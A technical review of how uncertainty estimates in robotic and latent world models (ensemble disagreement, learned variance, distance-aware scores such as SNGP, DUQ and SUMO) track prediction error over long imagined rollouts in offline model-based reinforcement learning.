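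They tested the method on DINO-WM with altered commands in Push-T and in a task with a cube. It detected all 113 alterations and raised no false alarms on held-out normal runs. In the main Push-T test, compensating for the estimated fault raised the success rate from 54% to 72%, compared with 78% for an arm without a fault. The alarms combined evidence from 50 episodes with the same fault, which a single robot would need time to collect. The method also requires the possible forms of the fault to be specified in advance. Its directions describe errors in carrying out commands, so they don't cover changes such as a slippery floor.

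## How uncertainty behaves over long imagined rollouts

Calculating a residual requires a new observation, and an imagined rollout receives none after its starting state. A planner that looks 50 steps ahead therefore has only the model's own uncertainty to rely on. Most uncertainty scores estimate how wrong only the next prediction may be, assuming the current state is correct. After the first step of a rollout, however, the current state is itself a prediction and may already be wrong.

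### Dynamics error and trajectory error

Suppose the cart hits its end stop at 1 m/s and bounces, but the model predicts that it stops dead. The imagined cart then stands still with its motor off, and the model correctly predicts that it stays there. From then on, the dynamics error is zero and the input is one of the most common in the dataset, so even an ideal one-step score would be low, although the real cart has rolled back about 25 cm.

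That 25 cm is a trajectory error, the distance between the imagined state and the state that the real system would have reached under the same actions. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, give a limit on how fast it can grow. Suppose the dynamics error is never more than ε, and two states that differ by some distance lead to predictions that differ by at most c times that distance. If eₖ is the trajectory error after k steps, then

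eₖ₊₁ ≤ c·eₖ + ε

because the model carries the old error forward and adds a new one. Starting from the true state, this gives

eₖ ≤ ε(1 + c + c² + … + cᵏ⁻¹)

With ε = 0.01 m/s, the limit on the error after 50 steps is about 0.1 m/s for c = 0.9, 0.5 m/s for c = 1 and 11.6 m/s for c = 1.1. The same one-step error can therefore stay small or become very large, depending on c. The error in the predicted return can grow even faster, since its limit rises with the square of the rollout's length when c = 1 and there is no discounting.

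A small c keeps a rollout stable but does not guarantee accuracy. For example, a model that predicts the same next state for every input has c = 0, so its rollouts stay bounded, but ε may still be very large.

Whether a one-step score is enough depends on its use. MOPO's bound requires only the dynamics error at each imagined state, because the bound already accounts for the effect of a mistake on later rewards. For that purpose, the score should be high when the cart hits the end stop and can be low afterwards. But if a planner uses the score to judge whether the cart will be where the rollout puts it at step 50, a low score at that step is misleading.

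### Imagined rollouts that return to familiar states

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) compares one-step uncertainty with trajectory error in recurrent state-space models (RSSMs). RSSMs are the latent world models used by Dreamer, a family of algorithms that train policies from camera images. While the robot acts, an encoder updates the latent state with each new image. Imagined rollouts have no images, so a transition network predicts each latent state from the previous one and the action. Another network predicts the reward.

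The experiments used two versions of the RSSM, one with continuous latent variables and one with discrete ones, on four simulated tasks. One task was to swing up a pole on a cart, and the others were to make a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move forwards. Each task had five training runs with different random seeds. Each run had a separate ensemble of five networks trained to predict the next latent state, and the disagreement between their predictions was the measure of uncertainty. The RSSM generated the rollouts, and the ensemble only assessed them.

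To find starting states, Berger and colleagues generated 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random states in each run. They took the ten states with the least disagreement as familiar and the ten with the most as unfamiliar, then started new 50-step rollouts from each. They also trained a decoder to convert latent states into positions of the robot's body, and compared the decoded positions with those the simulator produced under the same actions.

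Disagreement stayed low and steady in rollouts from familiar starts. In rollouts from unfamiliar starts, it began high but quickly fell to the same level. The physical discrepancy kept growing in both cases. When the model received a new image before each prediction, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones. The decoder could therefore recover positions well enough when the latent state was right, which suggests that most of the growing discrepancy came from the imagined dynamics.

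Over rollouts from all the random starts, the model also consistently predicted more reward than the simulator gave for the same actions, though its reward predictions were accurate when it received images.

Berger and colleagues explain these results by suggesting that imagined rollouts are drawn towards parts of the latent space that the training data cover well. For example, if a walker starts off balance, the model might predict that it will return to its usual stride within a few steps, even if the real walker would fall. Each imagined stride then resembles the training data, so the ensemble members' predictions agree. The model also predicts the reward for walking well, because well-covered regions tend to correspond to successful behaviour.

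To look for this attraction, they projected the latent states onto two dimensions and drew arrows showing how the model moves from one state to the next. A rollout from an unfamiliar state joined the main streams of arrows. They then did the same for an ensemble that predicts HalfCheetah's physical states directly, taken from an earlier algorithm called Infoprop. Its rollout from an unfamiliar state became unstable, with large errors and high uncertainty. This kind of failure is easier to detect because the ensemble's members disagree while their predictions are going wrong.

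They suspect that the attraction comes from training RSSMs as a form of variational autoencoder (a network that compresses its input into a noisy code and reconstructs the input from it). They have not tested this explanation, but if it is right, better uncertainty estimates alone would not remove the attraction.

### Other explanations for the falling uncertainty

Berger and colleagues caution that the arrow maps are qualitative and provide observations, not definitive findings. Each map shows selected rollouts from the best training run for a task. For the continuous version of the model, the map reduces 230 numbers to two, so rollouts that look close together may be far apart in the other dimensions. The contrast with Infoprop also involves a different version of the cheetah task.

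The curves of disagreement and discrepancy are firmer evidence, since they average hundreds of rollouts. But how the starting states were chosen may explain part of the fall in disagreement. States picked for the highest disagreement out of tens of thousands will usually be followed by states with less, even without any attraction. Some of these states also came from rollouts that replayed a fixed list of actions, which no longer suited the imagined situation. In the new rollouts the policy chose its own actions, so this mismatch could disappear.

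Neither effect explains why the discrepancy grew from familiar starts while disagreement stayed flat. Small, steady one-step errors would produce this pattern, because they would add up over the rollout while a one-step score should stay flat. Berger and colleagues report only the accumulated discrepancy, so their results show that disagreement is a poor guide to trajectory error but not that it would fail as a one-step penalty. To find out whether disagreement stays low on the false transitions that bring a rollout back to familiar states, researchers would have to measure the dynamics error at each imagined state, as Lu and colleagues did for state-based models.

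The high reward predictions could also arise because the policies were trained inside these models. Such training favours overestimated rewards whether or not the latent states drift towards familiar regions.

Khan and Šiljak looked for the same effect in their frozen-feature model, but disagreement kept rising over 50 imagined steps. The only similar result came from rollouts with unusual actions, where disagreement ended below its ordinary level. Their model uses a short window of frames instead of a recurrent state, and its encoder is never trained on the task. Either difference could matter, so the attraction may be specific to RSSMs or similar models.

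### Disagreement in a walking robot's model

The longest rollouts in this literature with both a stated uncertainty and a careful check of it come from a model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) adds an ensemble to the Robotic World Model to create RWM-U. RWM-U uses the last 32 steps of the robot's motion to predict 45 quantities, including the body's velocities and the joints' angles and torques. A policy then trains in imagined rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds of walking, with the ensemble's disagreement subtracted from the reward.

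Li and colleagues plotted disagreement next to prediction error and concluded that it "closely follows the trend of the prediction error". They also describe uncertainty as "effectively propagated over long horizons", but they give no correlation or coverage figure. They ran their policies on real robots, which shows that the whole method can work but not how well disagreement measures error.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* tests these statements on the trained model that Li and colleagues released and on rebuilt versions of it. The main test uses 20 separate stretches of recorded walking, each 400 steps long. The model receives the first 32 steps of each stretch and predicts the rest from its own output and the recorded actions.

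Disagreement ranks errors very well over 100 imagined steps, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It also beat a step counter at every rollout length from 8 steps upwards. The comparison matters because disagreement and error both tend to increase during a rollout, so a counter might have done as well, as it did for Khan and Šiljak. Nobody knows which recordings the released model trained on, and they may include the test data, but disagreement also beat the counter in rebuilt ensembles tested on episodes they had not trained on.

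Some of the correlation comes from differences between whole rollouts. Over 368 steps, the linear correlation between disagreement and error is 0.61, but it falls to 0.42 after adjusting for step number and rollout difficulty. Over the first 8 or 32 steps, the adjusted correlation can't be distinguished from zero. Disagreement is therefore more useful for identifying rollouts with large errors than for identifying which steps within a rollout have large errors.

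The size of the disagreement is a very poor match for the size of the errors. The table gives results for the released model, and each row covers all steps up to the stated number. If the disagreement were calibrated and the errors normally distributed, the middle column would show 0.8 and the last about 68%.

| Imagined steps | Average error divided by average disagreement | Share of true values within one standard deviation |
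|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 16.2% |
| 8 | 15.1 | 10.0% |
| 32 | 22.6 | 7.0% |
| 100 | 33.4 | 4.6% |
| 368 | 34.4 | 3.6% |

### Why the disagreement is too small

The ensemble's disagreement already understates its error at the first step, before errors can accumulate. The released model's average squared error at that step is 174 times what its disagreement implies. Rebuilt ensembles of the same design are less overconfident, with a factor of 7.6 on unseen episodes. As theory predicts, disagreement leaves out any error that all the members share, and changing later steps of the rollout cannot correct this omission.

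The design also makes the members more alike. All five share one recurrent network, called the trunk, which turns the robot's recent motion into features. Each member adds only a small output network, so 89% of its parameters are shared with the others. As with a shared image encoder, information the trunk discards can't make the members' predictions differ.

To estimate the effect of sharing a trunk, the reproduction compared these ensembles with five separately trained models. At 100 steps on unseen episodes, separate training reduced the ratio of error to disagreement from 10.5 to 5.2 and raised coverage from 8% to 15%. Most of the improvement came from larger disagreement, and the rest from better predictions. The comparison overstates the effect of sharing, because the separate models also had 3.5 times as many parameters in total and saw the data in different orders. It used only four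 stretches of walking, but a larger comparison with 20 stretches showed a similar improvement.

The growing gap in the table comes mainly from how the released evaluation code runs the rollout. After each step, the code averages the five members' predictions and gives every member this average as its next input. The members therefore start each step from the same state and history, so even at step 100 their disagreement reflects only one step of prediction.

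Suppose three models of the cart predict that friction slows it by 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11 m/s per step, and the true figure is 0.11. If all three receive the average predicted velocity at each step, the standard deviation of their next predictions stays at 0.008 m/s for as long as the cart is rolling, but after ten steps the average prediction is wrong by 0.1 m/s. If each model instead continues from its own predictions, their velocities after ten steps are 0.1 m/s apart, and the standard deviation is 0.08 m/s, close to the actual error.

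Rolling out the members separately had a similar effect on the robot model. At 100 steps, the released model's coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%. When the members were also trained separately, coverage was 60% for five models on four stretches of walking and 48% for three models on 20 stretches. Feeding back the average is therefore a large part of the problem at long range, but even without it, the members' disagreement is not a correct standard deviation.

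This finding applies to the evaluation code. During policy training, the released code continues each imagined rollout from one member's prediction instead of the average, and the reproduction did not test this. If the code still compares all five members' predictions from the state that member reached, it would still measure disagreement about a single step.

For an uncertainty penalty, the bound requires a one-step quantity. In the reproduction's analysis, the growing gap therefore counts as evidence against the claim that uncertainty propagates over long horizons, while the shortfall at the first step is the problem for the penalty.

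### A learned variance that shrinks to zero

Each member of RWM-U also predicts the variance of its own output, which Li and colleagues say captures aleatoric uncertainty. In the released model, the average error at the first step is 1,827 times the average learned standard deviation. Training pushes the standard deviation toward zero because the loss described earlier, a squared error on a sampled prediction, is smallest when the variance is zero.

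In Chua and colleagues' design, the penalty on the variance limits raises the lower limit. The RWM-U code instead defines the upper limit as the lower limit plus a learned gap. The penalty then shrinks the gap without moving the lower limit, and nothing stops the loss from pushing that limit down.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that the environment has little randomness. Recordings of a nearly deterministic robot can't rule this out, so the reproduction trained the same output network on artificial data whose noise varied 25-fold between inputs. With the loss in the released code, the learned standard deviation was 22 times too small and almost the same for every input. With a likelihood loss, its typical level was right, but it often failed to track how the noise differed between inputs.

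The collapse does not affect the RWM-U penalty, because the code discards the learned variance and penalises only the disagreement. But applying MOPO's original score, the largest learned standard deviation, to this model would subtract almost nothing from the reward. The fault may be uncommon, since only one of ten public repositories that use this kind of variance limit offers training with a sampled squared error, and only as an option.

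Replacing the loss does not fix the disagreement. Separately trained models with a likelihood loss had about the same coverage at 100 steps as those with the original loss. The likelihood loss sets each member's variance directly but has no term for the distance between the members' means.

### Rescaling the disagreement

The released model's disagreement is too small by a factor that grows over the rollout, so no single constant can correct it at every step. The factor that restores 68% coverage is 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps. A constant chosen at one step gives about the right coverage there but only 17 to 21% at 368 steps.

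A separate factor for each rollout length works better. The reproduction fitted these factors on nine episodes and tested them on the tenth, holding out each episode in turn. At every length, the share of errors within one standard deviation was at most ten percentage points from the target. At 100 steps, 84% of errors fell within two standard deviations instead of 95%, because very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

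The factors were less reliable for rebuilt models tested on unseen episodes. Coverage at 100 steps averaged 67%, but only 72 of 180 individual checks came within ten points of the target. Factors fitted on one model also worked poorly on another, so they would have to be refitted for each new model. The recordings came from a single robot walking on flat ground, so they can't show whether the factors hold for a different gait or terrain.

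Rescaling uncertainty by rollout length is appropriate for forecasting where the robot will be, but not for setting an uncertainty penalty. The scaling factors are larger at later steps to compensate for accumulated error, which MOPO's bound already covers. Multiplying the penalty by 31 at step 100 would therefore penalize many of the same errors again.

### Uses for a ranking without calibration

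Some decisions require only a ranking by uncertainty, not the size of any error. For example, a planner can drop the 10% of candidate rollouts with the most disagreement, and an engineer can choose which situations to record next. The robot results support the first use in particular, because disagreement separated bad rollouts from good ones better than it separated bad moments from good ones within a rollout. However, these results come from recorded walking, and a planner that searches for high reward may still find rollouts that are ranked wrongly.

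For a reward penalty, tuning λ can supply a missing constant factor. When Li and colleagues made the penalty too small, their policies exploited the model's errors, and when they made it too large, the robot often stood still or barely moved. However, they compared the settings by testing policies outside the model, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

A cut-off based on ensemble disagreement has a similar problem over long rollouts. When every member receives the average prediction as its next input, the same level of disagreement accompanies a much larger trajectory error at step 100 than at step 1. A cut-off tuned on short rollouts would then accept long ones whose final states are badly wrong.

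Safety margins require the model's uncertainty to be calibrated. Suppose the model predicts that the robot's foot will land 10 cm from the edge of a platform after 100 steps, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. That standard deviation implies that a fall is almost impossible. But if the true standard deviation is 31 times as large and the errors are normally distributed, the foot has about a 37% chance of landing beyond the edge.

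Even the ranking needs checking on rollouts of the length and kind the planner will use. In Berger and colleagues' rollouts from unfamiliar states, sorting the steps by disagreement would rank the late steps as safer than the early ones, although the late steps had larger physical errors.

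## Estimators that measure distance from the data directly

A dynamics model's training loss does not require its learned variance or ensemble disagreement to rise far from the data. Since 2018, researchers have built several scores that explicitly include distance from the data. Most of this work is on image classifiers, which choose between classes instead of predicting a next state, but two of the scores come from reinforcement learning.

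### Classifiers with low confidence far from the data

Ordinary ReLU classifiers become almost certain far from their training data, as Hein and colleagues proved. In 2019, Meinke and Hein prevented this by combining a classifier with two density models, which estimate how common an input is. One density, p_in, describes the training images, and the other, p_out, describes a large collection of unrelated images. With M classes, the probability of class y becomes

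p(y | x) = [p_c(y | x) p_in(x) + (λ/M) p_out(x)] / [p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)]

where p_c is the classifier's own probability and λ is the assumed ratio of unrelated inputs to familiar ones. Where p_in is much larger, the classifier's answer stands. Where p_out is much larger, every class gets a probability close to 1/M.

Each density is a sum of 100 bell curves, and every curve in p_out must be wider than every curve in p_in. Wider curves fall off more slowly, so p_out dominates far enough away. Suppose there are two classes, λ is 1, and each density is a single curve centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 for p_in and 10 for p_out. If the classifier is completely certain everywhere, the combined confidence is 0.95 at the centre, 0.79 at a distance of 2 and 0.50 at a distance of 4. The theorem gives a distance beyond which no class can have a probability above (1 + ε)/M, for any ε the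 user chooses.

Meinke and Hein tested the guarantee on regions around 200 images of random noise, searching each region for the image that made a classifier most confident. On all five datasets, the search always found noise that an ensemble of five networks classified more confidently than a typical real image. It never found such noise for the combined model, whose error rate on ordinary test images was about the same as a standard classifier's. The guarantee limits confidence far from the data even when the classifier's answer is correct.

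Rashid and colleagues get a similar effect without density models by adding an extra class that stands for "none of these". If G(x) is the list of features that the last layer receives, the ordinary class scores are linear in G(x), while the extra class has the score

z = w · G(x)² + b

where the square applies to each feature separately and all the weights in w are positive. For example, if an ordinary score is 0.5t and the extra score is 0.01t² for features of size t, the extra class wins once t exceeds 50. Rashid and colleagues proved that for a ReLU network it eventually wins in almost every direction. The proof relies on the features growing with distance, so it gives no protection against an unusual input whose features look ordinary.

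They measured how many unfamiliar images pass a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. When noise was scaled up 10,000 times, standard classifiers let through at least 99% of it and the new method let through none. On realistic unfamiliar images, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object) let through 51.1% without the extra class and 6.0% with it. An extra class without the squared features did about as well, at 5.7%. Both versions had trained on 300,000 random images as examples of the extra class, which probably explains most of the improvement on realistic images. A method that fits a density to the features of an ordinary classifier rejected all the scaled noise but let through 38.0% of the realistic images, so good detection at extreme distances is weak evidence of good detection at moderate ones.

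### Networks that preserve distances

In a network with feature collapse, distances between features can't reveal unfamiliar inputs. DUQ, a method by van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, addresses this for classifiers. It gives each class c a central point e_c and scores an input by

K_c = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / 2nσ²)

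where f(x) is the list of features, W_c a learned matrix, n the length of e_c and σ a chosen length scale. The class with the largest K_c is the prediction, and uncertainty is high if even that K_c is small. With σ = 0.1, a typical difference of 0.1 per component gives K_c = 0.61, and a difference of 0.3 gives 0.01.

To discourage collapse, training adds the penalty

λ (‖∇ₓ Σ K_c‖² − 1)²

which grows if the scores change too quickly with the input or too slowly. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of why this works speculative, because the penalty acts only along the direction in which the scores change fastest, so collapse in other directions remains possible. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the penalty raised the AUC for detecting unfamiliar images from 0.861 to 0.927, close to the 0.933 of a five-network ensemble. It also lowered accuracy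 on familiar images from 94.2% to 93.2%.

SNGP first appeared in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). It replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance at an input with features h is

1 − kᵀVk, with kᵢ = exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖² / 2)

Here hᵢ are the features of training example i, and V is a matrix that depends only on the training data. Far from all the examples, the variance returns to its prior level, here 1. SNGP also limits the weights in the earlier layers. If each layer adds to its input a correction that changes by at most α per unit of distance, with α below 1, then after m layers

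(1 − α)ᵐ d ≤ feature distance ≤ (1 + α)ᵐ d

where d is the distance between the inputs. This rules out complete collapse, but with α = 0.5 and ten layers, the features could still shrink a distance about a thousandfold or stretch it 58-fold. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, say that strict preservation is probably undesirable anyway, because it would stop the network from learning much.

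Their results suggest that most of the improvement comes from the new last layer. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUC for detecting house numbers was 0.946 with an ordinary network, 0.964 with the Gaussian process layer alone, and 0.960 with both the layer and the weight limits. The new layer also improved calibration on corrupted images considerably, and adding the weight limits made almost no further difference.

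Later tests gave similar results. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) found that stronger limits on the features did not reliably improve detection or calibration. As images gradually changed, SNGP was the only method of this kind that was consistently better calibrated than an ordinary classifier's probabilities. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ was hard to train on two larger image datasets, reaching reasonable quality only after the researchers replaced its gradient penalty with limits on the weights like those in SNGP.

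### Random functions that stay in the ensemble

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) keeps the ensemble but changes its members. Each member k is the sum of a trained network f_k and a second network p_k, whose random weights never change:

prediction = f_k(x) + β p_k(x)

Training adjusts f_k until the sum fits the data. Where there are no data, nothing forces f_k to cancel p_k, so the members' predictions can still differ. The factor β controls how much they differ.

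In the earlier linear model of the cart, with recordings only from a level track, weight decay removed all disagreement about the effect of slope. Random priors would restore it, because weight decay shrinks only the trained part. But if the priors are linear, the members still agree about a force of 1000, since training has fixed the effect of force in each member's sum of prior and trained part. Curved priors could make them disagree there. How much would depend on the shape of the random functions and on how the trained networks extrapolate. The 2018 paper supports the method with an analysis of linear models and simple experiments, and leaves open which prior functions are appropriate.

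### The nearest recorded transition

In offline reinforcement learning, the dataset is available throughout training, so an algorithm can look up the nearest example. SUMO, by Qiao and colleagues, joins the state s, the action a and the predicted next state s′ into one vector and computes

u = log(1 + distance to the nearest recorded (s, a, s′))

In the SUMO paper's replay test on 15 datasets, SUMO's rank correlation with the true dynamics error averaged 0.83, compared with 0.71 for the largest pairwise difference and 0.70 for the largest learned standard deviation. The test did not include the ensemble standard deviation, which had narrowly outperformed both in Lu and colleagues' measurements. Replacing the usual uncertainty score with SUMO also raised the average return of four algorithms, for example from 59.7 to 69.3 for MOPO and from 85.6 to 88.2 for MOBILE. As with other penalties,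 these gains alone don't show that SUMO tracks error better.

SUMO's high correlation with error depends on including the predicted next state in the distance. On six of the datasets, including it raised the correlation from 0.63, for the state and action alone, to 0.83. SUMO is therefore partly a check on the prediction. Suppose the model predicts that a cart rolling at 1 m/s with its motor off will speed up to 3 m/s. The data contain similar states and actions but no similar transition, and the nearest one is about 1.5 away if velocities are in metres per second.

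The check can also fail. In the earlier end-stop example, the model wrongly predicts that a cart two centimetres from the stop will continue at 0.9 m/s. A cart three centimetres further back did continue at 0.9 m/s, so with positions in metres the nearest transition in the data is only about 0.04 away. The correct prediction for the fast cart, at 4 m/s, is about 2.8 from its nearest transition, so SUMO would penalise it much more than the wrong prediction.

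Qiao and colleagues derive the formula from the mismatch between the model and the true dynamics. Since the true dynamics are unknown, they substitute the recorded transitions and give every other transition a probability of zero. An accurate prediction in a region the data doesn't cover then counts as a mismatch. On the robot datasets, this evidently happened too rarely, or had too little effect, to spoil the correlation.

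### Disagreement and distance in latent world models

A direct comparison of distance with disagreement comes from Donna Vakalis's *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026). It covers three families of latent world models on a simulated running cheetah:

- PreJEPA predicts the features of a frozen image encoder.
- TD-MPC2 trains its features on the task.
- LeWorldModel learns from video without rewards.

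In the PreJEPA family, disagreement had a rank correlation with error of 0.678 on inputs typical of the task policy, but only 0.027 on inputs from random behaviour. Adding a measure of distance is an obvious remedy if disagreement fails away from the data. Vakalis gave equal weight to disagreement, expressed as a percentile, and to a distance score computed from the model's features. Over all the PreJEPA test inputs, this mix ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone, by 0.024 (interval 0.009 to 0.040). She then applied the same formula, without refitting it, to three separately trained models from each of the other two families. The table gives the rank correlation with error.

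| Model family | Disagreement | Distance alone | Equal mix | Change from adding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.756 | −0.020 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.388 | −0.028 |

Both losses are small, but neither 95% interval includes zero, and the mix did worse in all three LeWorldModel runs. Distance alone did much worse than disagreement in both families. On the robot datasets, distance for the state and action also ranked errors less well than the better ensemble scores.

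Vakalis did not test why the mix helped in one family and hurt in the others. Simple arithmetic suggests an explanation. If disagreement and distance have the same spread, correlations of r₁ and r₂ with error, and a correlation of q with each other, an equal mix has a correlation with error of

(r₁ + r₂) / √(2(1 + q))

This formula is for linear correlation, so it is only approximate for ranks. For LeWorldModel, it gives the equal mix a correlation of only 0.39 even if the two scores were unrelated (q = 0), which is below the 0.417 for disagreement alone. Distance was too weak a signal there to be given half the weight. With a quarter of the weight, the formula gives 0.44, so distance may still have contained some useful information.

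For TD-MPC2, distance was a fairly good signal. An equal mix of distance and disagreement would have reached 0.92 if the two scores were unrelated. The observed 0.756 implies that they overlapped, with q at about 0.47. When q is above roughly 0.40, the overlap is large enough that the mix does worse than disagreement alone.

In PreJEPA, disagreement was nearly useless on random inputs, so almost any informative second score could improve the ranking there. This would explain the gain, but checking it would require the separate correlations over all PreJEPA inputs, which Vakalis doesn't give. The kind of error may also matter, since she describes it as future-feature error for PreJEPA and endpoint error for the other two families.

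These results rule out only one fixed formula for combining distance and disagreement, on one task. A weight fitted separately to each model could do better, but fitting it requires known errors, which an offline learner has only for recorded transitions. The study also did not test whether either score improves a policy.

### The case for distance

Disagreement between ensemble members can't reveal an error they all share. Distance from the training data, measured in physical units, doesn't depend on how the networks extrapolate, so it doesn't shrink when they all extrapolate the same way.

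Liu and colleagues argue formally that, to minimise its worst-case loss, a classifier must be able to measure how far an input is from its training data. They assume that the true outcomes could be anything outside the region the data cover. Under that assumption, the worst-case loss is smallest when the model's predictions are used inside the region and every class gets the same probability outside it. They acknowledge that the assumption is conservative. If a classifier has been trained on other kinds of truck, it is reasonable for it to give "truck" a higher probability for a pickup, even if the training data included no pickups.

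For a dynamics model, distance can even provide the upper bound on error that MOPO's guarantee needs. Suppose the true next state changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and the model's prediction by at most L̂. Then for any training example xᵢ,

error at x ≤ error at xᵢ + (L + L̂) × distance from x to xᵢ

The bound holds at every input, however the model extrapolates, but it can be very loose. For the fast cart, with L and L̂ both equal to 1 and a distance of 2 m/s, it allows an error of 4 m/s, although the actual error is close to zero. Near the end stop, moving the starting point by three centimetres changes the next velocity by 1.8 m/s, so L must be at least 60 per metre. If that constant applied to the whole track, the bound would be at least 6 m/s at a point ten centimetres from the nearest example.

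### The case for error estimates

MOPO's bound depends on the model's dynamics error rather than its distance from the training data, so a good error estimate lets a policy use accurate predictions far from that data. A distance penalty discourages the fast cart whether or not the model has learned the physics correctly.

An error estimate also depends less on the choice of metric than a distance estimate does. Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe a classifier with two inputs, both usually between about −3 and 3, where only the sign of the first affects the answer. They then consider the input (1, 1000). The 1000 deserves attention if it is a medical measurement, but the classifier is right to ignore it if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The training data can't settle which case applies, so the engineer has to decide what counts as far from the data.

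Using learned features still requires choosing a distance metric. Li and colleagues argue that the best metric depends on the unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has seen when choosing it. Only a few features distinguish any particular kind of unfamiliar input from the training data, and variation in the other features can hide the difference. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that, in practice, distance-based detectors for image classifiers easily detect images from a very different source but often miss new classes from the same source, because these stay close to the training data in feature space.

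### Exploration, penalties and alarms

In exploration, a robot chooses what to try next so that its model improves. Disagreement between ensemble members suits this purpose because it is highest on questions that the data have left open. Choosing by distance would send the cart to 4 m/s even if the model already predicts its motion there correctly, and in van Amersfoort and colleagues' example it would favour one new planetary temperature after another. The main danger of using disagreement is that the members may agree on a wrong answer, so that the robot never collects the data that would correct it. Randomised priors address this directly. Misplaced uncertainty does relatively little harm in exploration if the action is safe to try, since the result becomes new training data.

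An offline penalty has no such correction, and the bound that justifies it requires a score that tracks error. In both the robot datasets and the latent world models, disagreement was a better starting point than input distance. For robots with a few dozen physical measurements, SUMO did better than disagreement, but it needs sensible units and a separate check near contacts such as the end stop. Vakalis recommends using disagreement by default and retesting any added distance term on each new family of models.

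Distance could instead serve as an outer limit that ends a rollout only when it goes far beyond the data. The policy could still use accurate predictions in unfamiliar regions within the limit, and errors shared by the whole ensemble could not take a rollout arbitrarily far from the data. A strict limit would probably hurt performance, since NEUBAY did badly when Ni and colleagues tightened its cut-off on disagreement. None of the studies described here tests a loose distance limit combined with an error penalty.

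An alarm signals a person or a backup controller to take over. Distance works well as a trigger for unfamiliar inputs, such as images from a new camera, because there is no evidence yet that the model's predictions on them are reliable, even if they happen to be right. An unnecessary check is better than the crash a missed alarm could cause. But if alarms are too frequent, the robot stalls, as it did with the disagreement-based safety filter in a complex scene. If a track has been oiled but looks the same as before, the alarm has to be based on the residual instead.
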